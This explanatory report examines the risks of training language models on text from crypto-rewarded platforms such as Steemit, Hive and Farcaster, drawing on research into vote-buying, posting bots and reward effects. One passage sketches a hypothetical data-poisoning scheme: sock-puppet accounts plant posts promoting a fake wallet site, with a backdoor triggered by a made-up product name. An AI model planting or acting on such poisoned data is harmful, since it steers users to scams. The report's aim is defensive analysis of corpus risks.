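# Training AI on open platforms that pay people to post: data poisoning and quality risks

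## How paid posts on open platforms become training data

Some social networks pay their users in cryptocurrency for what they write. On Steem, which started in 2016, and on Hive, which split from it in 2020, the author of a popular post and the users who voted for it earn tokens, units of a cryptocurrency that people can trade for money. Both platforms are permissionless, meaning that anyone can open accounts, post and copy all the data without an owner's approval. This makes them an easy source of text for companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These companies need enormous amounts of text for the training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns. People who assemble a corpus usually know where a page came from, but it is harder for them to tell why someone wrote it, and on these platforms the reason may simply be to earn tokens.

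### One post, from account to model

Posting on Hive requires an account. According to Hive's white paper (2020), existing accounts create new ones, either for a small fee or with a free allowance that larger investors can claim, and some services give newcomers accounts at no charge. The new user picks a name of 3 to 16 characters, which is their only identity on the system.

The account comes with pairs of cryptographic keys. To publish, the author signs the post with a private posting key, which cannot move money. The signature proves that the sender holds the account's key, but not who the sender is or how many other accounts they hold.

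Every three seconds, elected operators known as witnesses bundle the signed posts into a block and append it to the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold in full. The ledger is immutable, which means people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. When an author edits a post, the new version is added and the old one remains. Readers see posts through a front end, a website or app that displays posts from the shared database. A front end can hide a post, but the text stays on the chain and another front end can show it.

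On Steem and Hive, users lock up tokens as stake, and the size of a user's stake determines how much their vote counts. Posts are paid from a reward pool, a fixed sum of new tokens. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Li and Palanisamy, 2019) reports that Steem's daily pool held about 53,800 tokens in August 2018, or roughly $134,500 at the paper's exchange rate. Posts split that pool by the weight of the votes each received in its first seven days.

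Anyone can now copy the text in one of two ways. The first is with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archives many model developers use, runs a crawler that gives priority to addresses near the well-linked core of the web. Its September 2026 archive holds 2.17 billion pages. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. The owner of one front end can therefore keep the crawler off that website, but not off other websites that show the same posts.

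Programs can read Steem's blockchain directly, without going through the websites, using a public interface that provides the data block by block. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2021), in *SteemOps*, used it to collect more than 38 million blocks and extracted about 904 million operations, including about 92 million posts and replies. Their dataset lists who posted what and when but leaves out the text. The text is on the same chain, so someone building a corpus could keep it with little extra effort.

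Raw copies of the web contain a lot of junk, so developers clean them with quality filters and deduplication, neither of which checks whether a post is true. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which collected pages stay in the corpus. A rule might drop pages that have hardly any text or that keep repeating one line. A classifier might score each page by how closely it resembles writing that the classifier's makers consider good, such as encyclopedia articles. Deduplication then removes repeated copies, including near-copies that share most of their word sequences. Paid posting platforms produce many copies, because one post can appear on several front ends and because Hive began as a copy of Steem, so older posts exist on both chains.

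The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from the corpus. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Over a very large corpus, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and habits this way, from both good and bad pages. Any influence our Hive post had is mixed into the same numbers as everything else, so nobody can look up the post in the finished model and delete it.

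### Pay, cheap accounts and permanence

Paying for posts changes how much people write and why they write. Steem (2017), the older platform's white paper, commits the blockchain to distributing a fixed amount of currency regardless of how much work people do or how they vote, so the only decision left is whom to pay. Even if every post on a given day is poor, the best of them still earn currency. The white paper compares the payouts to a lottery, in which people overestimate their chances and do more work than the expected reward would justify. It also tolerates abuse, on the grounds that people who game the votes "are still doing work" and that paying them is at least as useful a way to distribute a currency as Bitcoin mining. That may well be right about currency, but it doesn't address whether the posts are good enough to train on.

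Pay could also attract good writers who would not post for free, and one of the white paper's goals is to produce the best discussions on the internet. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring them.

When pseudonymous accounts are easy to create, one person can post a claim under fifty names and make it look like fifty independent reports. If a developer removes everything posted under one name known for spam, the posts under the other forty-nine remain, and deduplication may miss them if the spammer has reworded each copy.

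A moderator on an ordinary site may delete a planted post before the next crawler arrives, but a post on Hive can't be removed from the blockchain. Even if every popular front end hides it, anyone who reads the chain directly can still find it years later. The record of who posted, who voted and who paid whom also stays open to researchers, and much of what is known about abuse on Steem comes from that record.

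### What stake does and does not prevent

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one person or group runs and passes off as separate people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among the participants. A permissionless platform deliberately has no such authority. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) adds that a new account on a public blockchain costs almost nothing. If every account had one vote, one person could therefore outvote a hundred honest readers by opening 101 accounts.

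Weighting votes by stake removes this advantage. If someone splits *S* tokens evenly over *k* accounts, each account's vote has weight *S*/*k*, so the *k* votes add up to *S*, the same as one vote from a single account holding all the tokens. Voting often does not help either, because each vote uses up part of a user's voting power, which on Steem recharges at 20% a day. Splitting the tokens does not avoid this limit.

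The drawback of weighting votes by stake is that wealthier users have more influence over which posts rise. Kiayias and colleagues built a mathematical model of Steem's voting in which each reader rates a post from 0 to 1, and the post's true worth is the sum of those ratings, with everyone counting equally. They proved that whenever readers hold unequal stakes, there is some list of posts for which the post with the highest true worth fails to reach the top, even if everyone votes honestly. For example, leaving out some minor terms in the formula, suppose Ann has 10 tokens and Ben has 2. Ann rates post A at 1 and post B at 0.4, while Ben rates A at 0 and B at 1. Post B has the higher true worth, 1.4 against 1, but when the ratings are weighted by stake, A scores 10 and B scores 4 + 2 = 6, so A ranks first.

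Equal stakes do not entirely solve this problem. With Steem's settings, the model ranks any list of up to 70 posts perfectly, but it misranks some longer lists because voters have to cast some of their votes before their voting power has recovered. The same paper also simulates a ring of voters who all back one post that nobody likes. Once the ring reached a certain size, adding a few more members badly damaged the whole ranking. Each member held as much stake as an honest voter, so the simulation describes a group that has bought stake, not one using empty accounts, which would have had no effect.

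Holders can also sell the influence that comes from their stake. Vote-buying means paying an account to vote for a post so that the post earns a larger reward, and accounts with large stakes are the ones worth paying. Steem's white paper responds that large holders have the most to lose if abuse lowers the value of their tokens, and that many small holders can together cancel a bad vote with negative votes. Both arguments depend on people making an effort to prevent a loss they share with everyone else.

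Stake-weighted voting protects the reward pool, but it does not stop someone who only wants to get text into a training corpus. Votes determine what a post earns and how prominently a front end shows it, but the post goes on the chain regardless. The Hive white paper gives the example of an account with no stake that can publish two text posts in a given period, out of a small allowance that refills by 20% a day. A thousand such accounts could publish about two thousand posts in that period without receiving a single vote. A crawler might miss most of them because few pages would link to them, but a direct feed would copy them along with the popular posts.

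### Low quality, poisoning and recycled output

It is easy to lump everything that can go wrong here together as bad data, but there are separate harms involved, with different causes.

The most common risk is low-quality posts written without any intent to harm a model. For example, someone who has probably never thought about language models posts a stock photo and a cheerful greeting every morning because each post brings in a few votes. If a corpus contains enough of these posts, a model trained on it learns to produce filler, or at least part of its training is wasted.

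Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. For example, a thief with a fake website for a real cryptocurrency wallet might open forty accounts and use each to recommend the site, in different words, as the wallet's official support page, hoping that a chatbot will one day repeat the recommendation. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a certain phrase or condition is present. A model with a backdoor might give the thief's link only when a user mentions a particular made-up product name and answer every other question about wallets correctly, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

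Developers may also end up training models on the output of other models, as when a user has a chatbot write ten posts a day to collect the rewards and a developer later trains a new model on those posts. If this repeats over successive generations of models, it can cause model collapse, in which the models' output becomes less varied and less accurate. Collapse is much less likely after a single round, or when a modest share of machine-written text is mixed with plenty of human writing.

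One post can belong to all of these categories at once, since a poisoner can use a chatbot and the result can be dull. They are still worth separating because a defence against one may do nothing about another. A quality filter has a fair chance of catching the morning greetings. But the thief will write posts that look like normal advice so that they pass the filter, and chatbot prose is fluent enough that a filter favouring fluent writing may score it above human writing. Keeping only posts with many votes would reduce filler if the votes were honest, but it would let through posts that somebody had paid to promote.

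### Degrees of openness

Not every platform has all of these features in full. Steem and Hive come closest, storing the text of every post on the blockchain. Farcaster, a social network from 2020 with close ties to the cryptocurrency Ethereum, puts only accounts and a few other records on a blockchain. Its posts travel between independent servers called hubs, each meant to hold a copy of the whole network. For *Behind Farcaster*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran two hubs, one in Asia and one in Europe, without needing anyone's permission. By March 2025 they had gathered about 240 million posts from a network with just over a million registered accounts.

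Farcaster users rent storage, and when an account exceeds its limit, the network's hubs delete its oldest posts. Farcaster's *Messages* documentation page puts the limit at 5,000 posts per unit of storage, while a guide from Neynar, a company that supplies software for the network, puts it at 100. Users can also delete a post, which removes its contents but leaves a marker. Neither process removes copies that outsiders have already made. The documentation also notes that post timestamps are unverified and that users can backdate them. Keeping only posts dated before chatbots became common may therefore fail to exclude machine-written text.

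Farcaster charges rent, which makes holding many accounts more expensive than on Hive, but one company has more control over the network than its design suggests. In January 2026 Neynar took over Farcaster from the company that had been developing it, and Rish and Manan (2026), in *Neynar is acquiring Farcaster*, announced that Neynar would maintain the protocol and run the main app. Outsiders can still run hubs and build apps. Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols*, found that apps have much of the power over what Farcaster's users see, so whoever runs the biggest app has a good deal of influence, though not over what the hubs store.

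Unlike open platforms, X (formerly Twitter) has an owner who can delete posts, close accounts and set the terms for using its data. Developers who want the data through official channels must accept an agreement with the company (X, 2025), and paying subscribers must also verify a phone number. Vidonne (2025) reported that since June 2025 the terms have forbidden developers to use X's content to train foundation or frontier models, which are large, general-purpose models. Outside companies have also let people earn tokens for posting on X, but the owner had the power to stop this.

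## Steemit: bought votes and posting bots

Text from Steemit, the original website for posting on the Steem blockchain, went into C4, a corpus that many developers have used to train models. Steem paid its users to find good posts, so votes and payouts might help someone choose which Steemit posts to use. Researchers who tested how well this worked, using the public record of votes and payments, found a busy market in votes and many accounts that posted automatically. They still disagree about whether better writing earned more money.

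### How a vote became money in 2018

Li and Palanisamy found no formal account of how Steemit calculated rewards, so they worked out the rules from its source code. The rules described here applied in August 2018, and some changed later.

Steem counts stake in units called VESTS, with about 2,000 VESTS for each STEEM (the main token) that a user locks up. Users can lend stake to each other. What counts in a vote is therefore the user's effective stake, meaning the stake they own, minus what they have lent, plus what they have borrowed. Each user also has voting power, which starts at 100%, and chooses a weight from 0% to 100% for each vote. The vote then gives the post a number of reward shares, *r*:

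*r* = *V* × (*p* × *w* − 0.0049) / 50

Here *V* is the voter's effective stake, *p* is their voting power and *w* is the weight they chose. The 0.0049 changes a full vote by only about half a percent. (Kiayias and colleagues, who modelled the same rule, add a term of about that size where Li and Palanisamy subtract it.)

For example, a large holder called Clara has locked up 100,000 STEEM, worth $250,000 at the exchange rate in the paper, and has 200 million VESTS. If she votes with full power and full weight, the post gets 200,000,000 × 0.9951 / 50, or about 3.98 million shares. The vote also uses about 2% of her voting power, so if she votes again straight away, the next post gets only about 3.90 million. The 20% she recovers each day is enough for about ten full votes. She can cast more, but each one will be weaker.

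After seven days, the post's shares determine its part of the daily pool of about 53,800 STEEM. Suppose the posts competing for one day's pool have 53.8 billion shares in total, so that a million shares earn one STEEM. Clara's vote adds 3.98 STEEM to the post's payout, or about $10. The author receives 75% of the payout, and the people who voted for the post split the other 25%.

How the voters divide their quarter depends on when they voted. If the post's total payout is *P*, a voter receives

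0.25 × *P* × (√(*b* + *r*) − √*b*) / √*T* × min(*t*/30, 1)

where *b* is the number of shares the post had before the vote, *T* is its total after seven days, and *t* is the number of minutes between publication and the vote. The square roots favour early voters. If four equal votes earn a post $40, the voters' quarter is $10, of which the first voter gets $5.00, the second $2.07 and the last $1.34. But the final factor penalises anyone who votes in the first half hour. If the first voter votes one minute after publication, they get only a thirtieth of their $5, about 17 cents, and the author receives the other $4.83.

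When Li and Palanisamy plotted the timing of votes, they found one peak six seconds after publication and another at 1,803 seconds, in the first block after the penalty ended. Hardly anyone can read a blog post in six seconds, so those early voters must have been going by something else, such as the author's name, and many were probably using software.

### When a bought vote pays

An author who buys Clara's vote gains 75% of the $10 it adds, or $7.50. The author profits at any price below that, whether the post is a careful product review or a photo of lunch. If Clara votes within the first half hour, the author also receives part of the 25% set aside for voters and can pay a little more than $7.50. The author takes some risk, because the payout comes seven days after publication, and by then STEEM may be worth less or other users may have voted the post down.

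Clara could instead vote for her own posts and keep nearly the whole $10. But to use all her voting power this way, she would have to publish about ten posts a day, and other users might notice and downvote them. If she sells the vote for $7 and also earns $2 as a voter, she makes almost as much without writing anything. Ten sales a day at $7 would earn her about $25,500 a year, roughly 10% of the value of her stake.

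Steem later changed the split. *The role of cryptocurrency in the dynamics of blockchain-based social networks* (Ba, Zignani and Gaito, 2022) describes payouts that go half to the author and half to the voters. Under this rule, the most an author should pay for a $10 vote falls to $5, but Clara earns more as a voter, so she can lower her price. She and the author can still make nearly as much together as before, though more of the money may go to the post's other voters.

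### Counting the trades

To find out how common these deals were, Li and Palanisamy collected about 539 million operations by 1.12 million users, from Steem's launch in March 2016 to August 2018. These included 18.2 million token transfers. A vote buyer can use a transfer's memo field to tell the seller which post to vote for, so the researchers looked for transfers whose memo contained only a link to a recent post by the sender. They counted a transfer as a suspected trade if the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

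About 5.03 million transfers had a memo with only a link. The vote followed in 2,939,051 of these cases, or 16.17% of all transfers. The busiest seller made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 a vote. Many sellers were open about their business and had words like "boost", "promote" or "upvote" in their account names.

Vote sellers needed a lot of stake, and many of them rented it. Large holders lent their stake to the suspected bots for regular payments. One holder earned more than $1.5 million this way and was also behind the top-ranked of the witnesses who run the blockchain. According to its white paper, Steem relied on large holders to resist abuse, but a holder who rents out stake keeps all of the rent and bears only part of the loss if the token's price falls.

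The 16.17% is a share of transfers, not of posts or votes. Steemit's users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so the suspected trades were a small fraction of all votes, though many of them involved votes with far more stake than an ordinary reader's. Li and Palanisamy also didn't assess the posts themselves, so a good post whose author paid to promote it counts the same as spam.

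The method misses some trades. It can't detect payments in other currencies, and the researchers expected smarter sellers to move to Bitcoin or to cryptocurrencies that hide who paid whom. It would also miss a buyer who added "thanks!" to the memo, or two authors who agreed to vote for each other without payment. A seller could also avoid detection by taking the money with one account and voting with another.

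It may also count some innocent cases. A writer might send a friend a small tip with a link to a new post, and the friend might vote for the post because they liked it. That can't explain 113,068 trades by one account, but it may explain some cases where people received only a few such payments.

Even so, few platforms allow a count like this. On an ordinary social network, someone who buys votes pays through a bank or a payment app, and only the company that runs the network can try to match the votes to the sellers. On Steem, anyone can download both the votes and the payments, so a developer who wanted to use posts from Steemit could run the same search and ignore the votes that authors had apparently bought. This would work best on older posts, written before sellers had much reason to hide.

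### Voting for oneself

Unlike vote buying, self-voting leaves no payment to trace, though the votes are public. If every holder used all their voting power on their own posts, each would receive a share of the reward pool in proportion to their stake. The rewards would then amount to interest on locked-up tokens, and people would post only to collect it.

Kiayias and colleagues proved that Steem's voting can misrank posts even if everyone votes honestly. The proof's limit of 70 posts comes from how long voting power takes to recover. A voter needs 2,895 blocks, or about two hours and 25 minutes, to regain the power used by one full vote. Seven days contain 201,600 blocks, enough for 69 full recoveries, so a voter can cast 70 votes at full strength in that time.

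They also simulated honest voting. With 270 voters, equal stakes and 70 posts, the final ranking was in perfect order, but with 300 voters and 100 posts, only the top three posts were in the right places. Steemit's users published far more than 100 posts a week, so even honest voters with equal stakes could not have ranked them all reliably.

The researchers' other simulation had 100 posts, 100 honest voters and a voting ring of between 1 and 100 members, which damaged the ranking. The ring pushed its post well up the list, even though the researchers had made this as hard as they could. The post started at the bottom, honest voters considered only the top ten posts at any time, and even the ring's own members rated it at zero.

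The simulation is simpler than real self-voting because the ring has only one post and nobody publishes anything new after the start. It also leaves out the money, so it can't show how many people would find self-voting worthwhile. But better settings alone are unlikely to remove the problem. Kiayias and colleagues cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard which implies that in any useful voting system of this kind, people can sometimes gain by voting against their real opinions.

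### Accounts that post automatically

Other bots on Steemit produce large amounts of text. They matter more directly to someone building a corpus than vote-selling bots, which may never write a post. In *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) tried to detect these posting bots. Using data from February to December 2019, two annotators labelled 984 accounts with at least 40 posts or replies each, 325 as bots and 659 as humans.

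As their main test, the two annotators labelled an account a bot if it published ten or more texts in a row that followed a template and differed only in details such as numbers, names and links. A typical example is a reply that tells an author what percentage upvote they have received and from which account. The annotators made some exceptions. They counted an account as a bot if it copied news stories and wrote fewer than ten replies, and they counted someone who posted workout records from a fitness app with its own checks against cheating as a human. They worked separately, disagreed on about 4% of the accounts, and settled those cases by discussion.

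The researchers then trained programs to tell the two groups apart. Their main new measure compares each of an account's posts with the words that appear in many of them. They turned each post into a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every word it contained, and did the same for the account's frequent words. They then calculated the straight-line distance between each post's list and the list of frequent words. These distances vary a good deal when a person writes the posts but barely vary when the posts come from a template, and for many bots the variance was zero. Bots also tended to have a small vocabulary and to follow few other accounts.

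The best program combined these distances with measures used in earlier research on Facebook and Twitter. Tested on accounts it had not trained on, it detected about 92% of the bots, and about 86% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 88.9 out of 100. When the researchers added twelve measures based largely on token transfers, the best score fell slightly to 88.3.

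These are good scores, but the test was easier than it looks. The annotators had labelled accounts largely by how repetitive their posts were, and the program's most useful measures were also of repetition. Kim and colleagues reply that their labels did not depend entirely on similar text, and cite the copied news as an example. A third of the accounts in the sample were bots. If only one in twenty were, a program with the same error rates would flag more humans than bots. The annotators also labelled few accounts in languages they didn't know well.

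Repetitive posts like these are probably among the least harmful for training, because deduplication and simple filters remove much of the templated text and copied news stories. The researchers noted that users voted down obvious spam and that bots had therefore evolved to write more meaningful posts. A current chatbot can write a different, fluent post every time, which leaves much less repeated wording for a program to detect. A high score on Steemit in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that bots can be detected there now.

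### Downvotes and retaliation

Until August 2019, a downvote, or vote against a post, used the same voting power as an upvote but earned the voter nothing. Anyone who downvoted a post to cancel a bought vote gave up what they could have earned by upvoting something else.

In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) studied downvotes on Steemit from April 2016 to March 2020, when Hive was splitting off. Most downvoters rarely used the feature. About 46% cast only one downvote, and fewer than 4% cast more than 100. About 14% of the most active group were suspected bots, and some of these worked together, with several accounts following a leader to downvote the same posts.

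The researchers identified bots by their names, looking for a word followed by a number, such as "cheetah01". This rough test will include some people with numbers in their usernames and miss any bot with an ordinary name. Some of the bots may also have been doing useful work, since the researchers would have counted a program that automatically votes down plagiarism the same as one used against a rival.

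About 9% of downvotes were between users who had downvoted each other. Sun and colleagues suggest these might be retaliation, though two users can also dislike each other's posts independently, or downvote similar posts to protect their own rewards. Downvoted posts covered much the same topics as Steemit's posts in general, so the researchers found no sign of organised campaigns against a particular subject. They concluded that a small number of users might have abused downvotes but that abuse was not widespread.

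On 27 August 2019, Steemit gave each user an additional pool of voting power for downvotes, so users no longer had to give up upvotes to oppose a post. In *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared activity just before and after that date. Upvotes by bots fell, and so did payments from users to bots, which suggests that fewer people thought votes were worth buying when others could cancel them more easily. But the amount of stake users lent to bots did not change significantly.

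The change also had drawbacks. Human users cast fewer upvotes, the total number of posts and comments fell, and more users downvoted each other in return. The researchers think people became more hesitant to post because they expected more negative feedback. That is plausible, but people may have published some of the missing posts only to promote them with bought votes, and readers would not have missed those. A comparison around a single date also can't separate the effects of the new pool from those of other changes made at the same time, including the even split between authors and voters that the same upgrade introduced.

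### Did better posts earn more?

Even with bought votes and bots, Steemit could still have paid good writers the most. To test this, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the votes, and few of the studies have one.

Mancino, Guidi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Striking the Balance*. They built a labelled dataset of Steemit posts and trained classifiers to recognise the ones that deserved a reward, using several sets of features associated with good social media content. Some classifiers did this well. After examining what Steemit had actually paid, the researchers concluded that its reward system failed to promote quality. Their result depends on how they defined a deserving post, and other people might label some posts differently, but they did judge the posts separately from their earnings.

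Ba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. They studied the top 10% of earners between December 2016 and March 2020. These users' rewards had almost no correlation with the number of posts and comments they published (0.07 to 0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and a somewhat higher correlation with the number of votes they cast (0.15 to 0.24). The researchers concluded that these users preferred promoting content to creating high-quality content.

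However, they counted posts without rating their quality. If Steemit had paid generously for a few excellent essays and nothing for hundreds of dull ones, the number of posts would also have had little to do with earnings. Looking only at top earners can also weaken correlations. Across all authors, Li and Palanisamy found that those who earned more tended to have more posts, followers and stake. Neither result shows whether better posts earned more, though the link with followers and stake suggests that an author's position mattered as well as their writing.

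Researchers at Florida International University (FIU) studied an earlier period and reached a more favourable view. Subramanian and Rouxelin's *Do cryptocurrency rewards improve platform valuations?* (2024) finds mainly that users contributed more when total rewards rose. FIU Business' own summary, *Stimulating Social Media With Crypto Incentives*, goes further and credits the rewards with improving both the quantity and the quality of posts. It reports that bloggers who received rewards were 4.7 to 6.2 times more likely to blog than those who did not, and that rewarded commenters were 27.2 to 32.6 times more likely to comment.

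Those figures measure only quantity, and they may overstate the effect of the rewards, since people who post more have more chances to earn something. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing users who were similar in other ways, but could not match them on everything, such as how much they enjoyed writing. Some of the summary's other numbers are also hard to accept. It gives 1.83 million commenters by November 2017, while Li and Palanisamy found only 1.12 million users of any kind by August 2018.

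The summary quotes co-author Hemang Subramanian, whose explanation weakens its opening claim about quality. He says rewards attract people who compete for them, which increases output at first but "does not lead to sustained higher-quality content". The disagreement with Mancino and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears. Rewards may have attracted some good writers early on, and quality may have declined as more people came for the money. The FIU data stop before the token's price peaked and collapsed, so they can't show what happened to quality afterwards.

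Studies also disagree about how the token's price affected posting. Ba and colleagues found that the number of posts and comments per day closely followed the price of STEEM, with a correlation of 0.91, and followed it even more closely with a delay of about two weeks. But Subramanian and Rouxelin found that higher token prices alone did not bring a surge in posting. The longer study includes the crash of 2018, when price and activity fell together, and a general loss of interest in cryptocurrency could have caused both declines. Either way, how much people wrote on Steemit depended heavily on money. *From whales to minnows* (2024), a study of a change meant to distribute rewards more fairly, likewise reports an increase in the number of posts, with a smaller effect among users who had more capital or a higher reputation.

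Bots seem to have encouraged human activity. Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, found that more bot engagement went together with more human engagement, although the link was weaker for posts that already had many votes. One possible reason is that a bot's vote makes a little-known post easier to find. That could be good for the platform, but people also respond to posts that annoy them or offer easy money, so a rise in engagement is poor evidence that the writing improved.

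A developer who wanted the better posts from Steemit would therefore do well to judge them by their text and give little weight to what they earned. The classifiers that Mancino and colleagues tested suggest this is possible, at least for posts like the ones they labelled. The selection would still be skewed towards some subjects. Guidi and Michienzi (2020), in *Evaluating Posts on the Steemit Blockchain*, found posts about art, food, travel and sport, but also a very large number about cryptocurrency, and in particular about Steemit and its users.

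## Farcaster: many tokens, more posts, little gain in quality

Steemit paid people from one reward pool under one set of rules, so an exploit worked across the whole platform. Farcaster has no reward token of its own, but anyone can issue one and decide what users must do to earn it. With several schemes running, a fault in one might matter less, and users could abandon a scheme that paid for junk.

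*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Farcaster's many tokens worked better than a single one. It found that several of the rewards led people to post more, but few brought them more likes, and some led to fewer reposts.

### What an account costs

To join Farcaster, a user registers on Optimism, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum with lower fees. The blockchain stores the user's numeric ID and the address that controls the account. The user's app signs each post, and anyone running a hub can check the signature against a key recorded on the blockchain.

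Farcaster posts are easy to copy. Yang and colleagues collected about 172 GB of social data from two hubs they ran, little enough to fit on a laptop. Since May 2025, outsiders have needed a newer kind of server, a Snapchain node, to collect the same data themselves. Dune, a company that hosts blockchain data for analysts, also offers all the posts on the network through its *Farcaster* page.

The main cost of an account is the yearly storage fee. *FIP-12*, Srinivasan's proposal for setting that fee, sought a price low enough for newcomers and high enough to discourage spam. Farcaster charged $7 in October 2023, then cut the fee to $5 that December, $3 in January 2024 and $2 in August 2024. The cuts made little difference to the number of new accounts, which jumped instead when someone announced free tokens or Farcaster launched a new feature. Yang and colleagues concluded that the exact fee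 hardly mattered to new users.

The fee would hardly matter to a spammer either. The wallet thief with forty accounts would pay $80 a year. According to Farcaster's *FIP* on storage redenomination, one unit of storage lets an account send 200 messages a day, so the thief could send up to 8,000 a day, though the hubs would keep only the newest.

### Tips, nominations and scores

Users can attach cryptocurrency wallets to their accounts. Yang and colleagues found 440,274 different tokens in these wallets, most of them junk that strangers had sent unasked. They narrowed the list to five that people used steadily: DEGEN, MOXIE, HIGHER, TN100X and USDC, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar.

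Users tip each other in all five tokens, either directly or through small apps inside Farcaster. Outside developers also paid out DEGEN and MOXIE through larger schemes. For DEGEN, users nominated a post by replying with an amount, such as "100 $DEGEN", and the developers added up the nominations each month to decide how much each author would receive. MOXIE's developers published a formula that gave points for posting, replying and locking up tokens.

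Farcaster started its own weekly rewards in February 2025. It ranks users by an undisclosed formula and pays them between $1 and $300 in USDC. Three quarters of recipients got $1. Even so, an account that qualified for two weeks would earn back its storage fee.

The schemes paid out far more than the tippers did. By late April 2025, the DEGEN scheme had distributed about $49.6 million, MOXIE's about $1.7 million and Farcaster's about $518,000, valued at the price on the day each payment arrived. Tips in all five tokens came to about $290,000. The DEGEN figure probably overstates what recipients could spend, since they could not all have sold at those prices. Half of the DEGEN recipients got $111 or less, while one received more than $492,000.

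DEGEN nominations also put payment instructions into the text. In the comments under *The Unwritten Rules of Warpcast* (Pichi, 2025), a guide to Farcaster's main app by a pseudonymous user, many readers thank the author and add a number of DEGEN, and other lines show how much the tipper has left to give. A quality filter could remove these tallies fairly easily, but a polite sentence that someone wrote mainly to pass on a tip is harder to recognise.

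### Comparing recipients with similar users

People who earn rewards tend to be active already, so simply comparing them with other users would be misleading. To get around this, Yang and colleagues took a complete copy of Farcaster's data on 27 April 2025. It held about 165 million posts and replies, of which more than three quarters were replies. This total is well below the one Ye and colleagues reported a month earlier, perhaps because the two teams treated deleted or discarded posts differently. Yang and colleagues combined the data with 87.7 million token transfers and focused on the 574,829 accounts with a wallet attached, about 64% of all valid accounts.

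The researchers first estimated how likely each user was to receive a given reward, based on account age, how much the user posted, replied, liked, reposted and followed, and which other tokens they had received. They then used propensity score matching to pair recipients with non-recipients who had been about equally likely to get the reward. This leaves out recipients without a close match, who probably include many of the most active. For the official USDC reward, the researchers matched only 7,217 of 28,181 recipients.

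The second method, difference-in-differences, compares changes within these pairs. Suppose recipients went from five posts a week to eight after their first reward, while their matches went from five to six without a reward. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two posts a week. Yang and colleagues compared the four weeks before the first reward with the four weeks after it.

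This works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the reward. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups were changing in the same way beforehand. Yang and colleagues ran this check on 81 combinations of nine kinds of activity and nine events (eight rewards, plus attaching a wallet). In 63 combinations, the groups changed in the same way in all four earlier weeks. In six, they diverged in one week, which the researchers accepted because people may post more when they expect a reward. The other 12 failed the check.

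They also adjusted for each user's other activity before and after the reward. Someone who posts twice as often will usually collect more likes, even if the posts are no better. Without the adjustment, rewards seemed to increase almost everything. The adjusted figures come closer to showing whether a user got more likes than their amount of activity would predict.

The adjustment can remove real effects of the reward. If a reward helps a user gain followers, and those followers like the user's posts, the adjustment may attribute the extra likes to the followers rather than to the reward.

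### Posts, likes and reposts

The table shows the adjusted results of Yang and colleagues for the weeks after a first reward.

| Reward | Posts | Likes received | Reposts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN tips | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| HIGHER tips | Rose (one uneven week in pre-test) | Did not rise | No clear change |
| MOXIE tips | Rose | Did not rise | No clear change |
| TN100X tips | No clear change | Did not rise | No clear change |
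| USDC tips | No clear change | Did not rise | No clear change |
| DEGEN nominations | Rose (one uneven week in pre-test) | Did not rise | Fell |
| MOXIE scores | Rose (failed pre-test) | Did not rise | Fell |
| Official USDC | No clear change | Rose | Fell |

The researchers say that most rewards boost posting. Posting rose after five of the eight rewards, but one of those five, MOXIE's scoring scheme, failed the pre-test. That scheme paid people for posting, so they had to post before they could earn anything, and their activity may well have been rising before the first payment. This would fit people posting for the money, but the method can't measure how much of the rise the reward caused.

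Users also received more replies after DEGEN nominations, but people made those nominations by replying, so some of the extra replies may have been more nominations.

Rewards were better at attracting followers. Users gained followers after receiving DEGEN or USDC, whether through tips or the larger schemes. In the results that passed the pre-test, they did not follow more people themselves and sometimes followed fewer.

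To see whether repeated rewards had a larger effect, the researchers looked only at recipients and fitted this equation:

change in activity = α + β × log(number of rewards) + adjustments for earlier activity

Yang and colleagues' equation relates posts per week to the logarithm of the number of rewards, with a coefficient (β) of 12.7 for DEGEN nominations. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the number of nominations is associated with 12.7 × 0.69, or about nine, more posts a week. Yang and colleagues instead describe the coefficient as about 13 more posts a week per reward. Doubling the number of official USDC rewards is associated with receiving about 51 more likes and 21 fewer reposts.

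The regression is also weaker evidence than the matched comparison. DEGEN users nominated posts they noticed, so someone who was becoming popular would post more and receive more DEGEN. The regression doesn't show whether the increase in posts or the increase in DEGEN came first.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the official reward encourages people to write posts that get quick likes rather than posts that others want to share. Recipients also gave more likes, which is consistent with people liking each other's posts to raise their scores. Either way, a developer who selected posts by likes would get a different set from one who selected by reposts.

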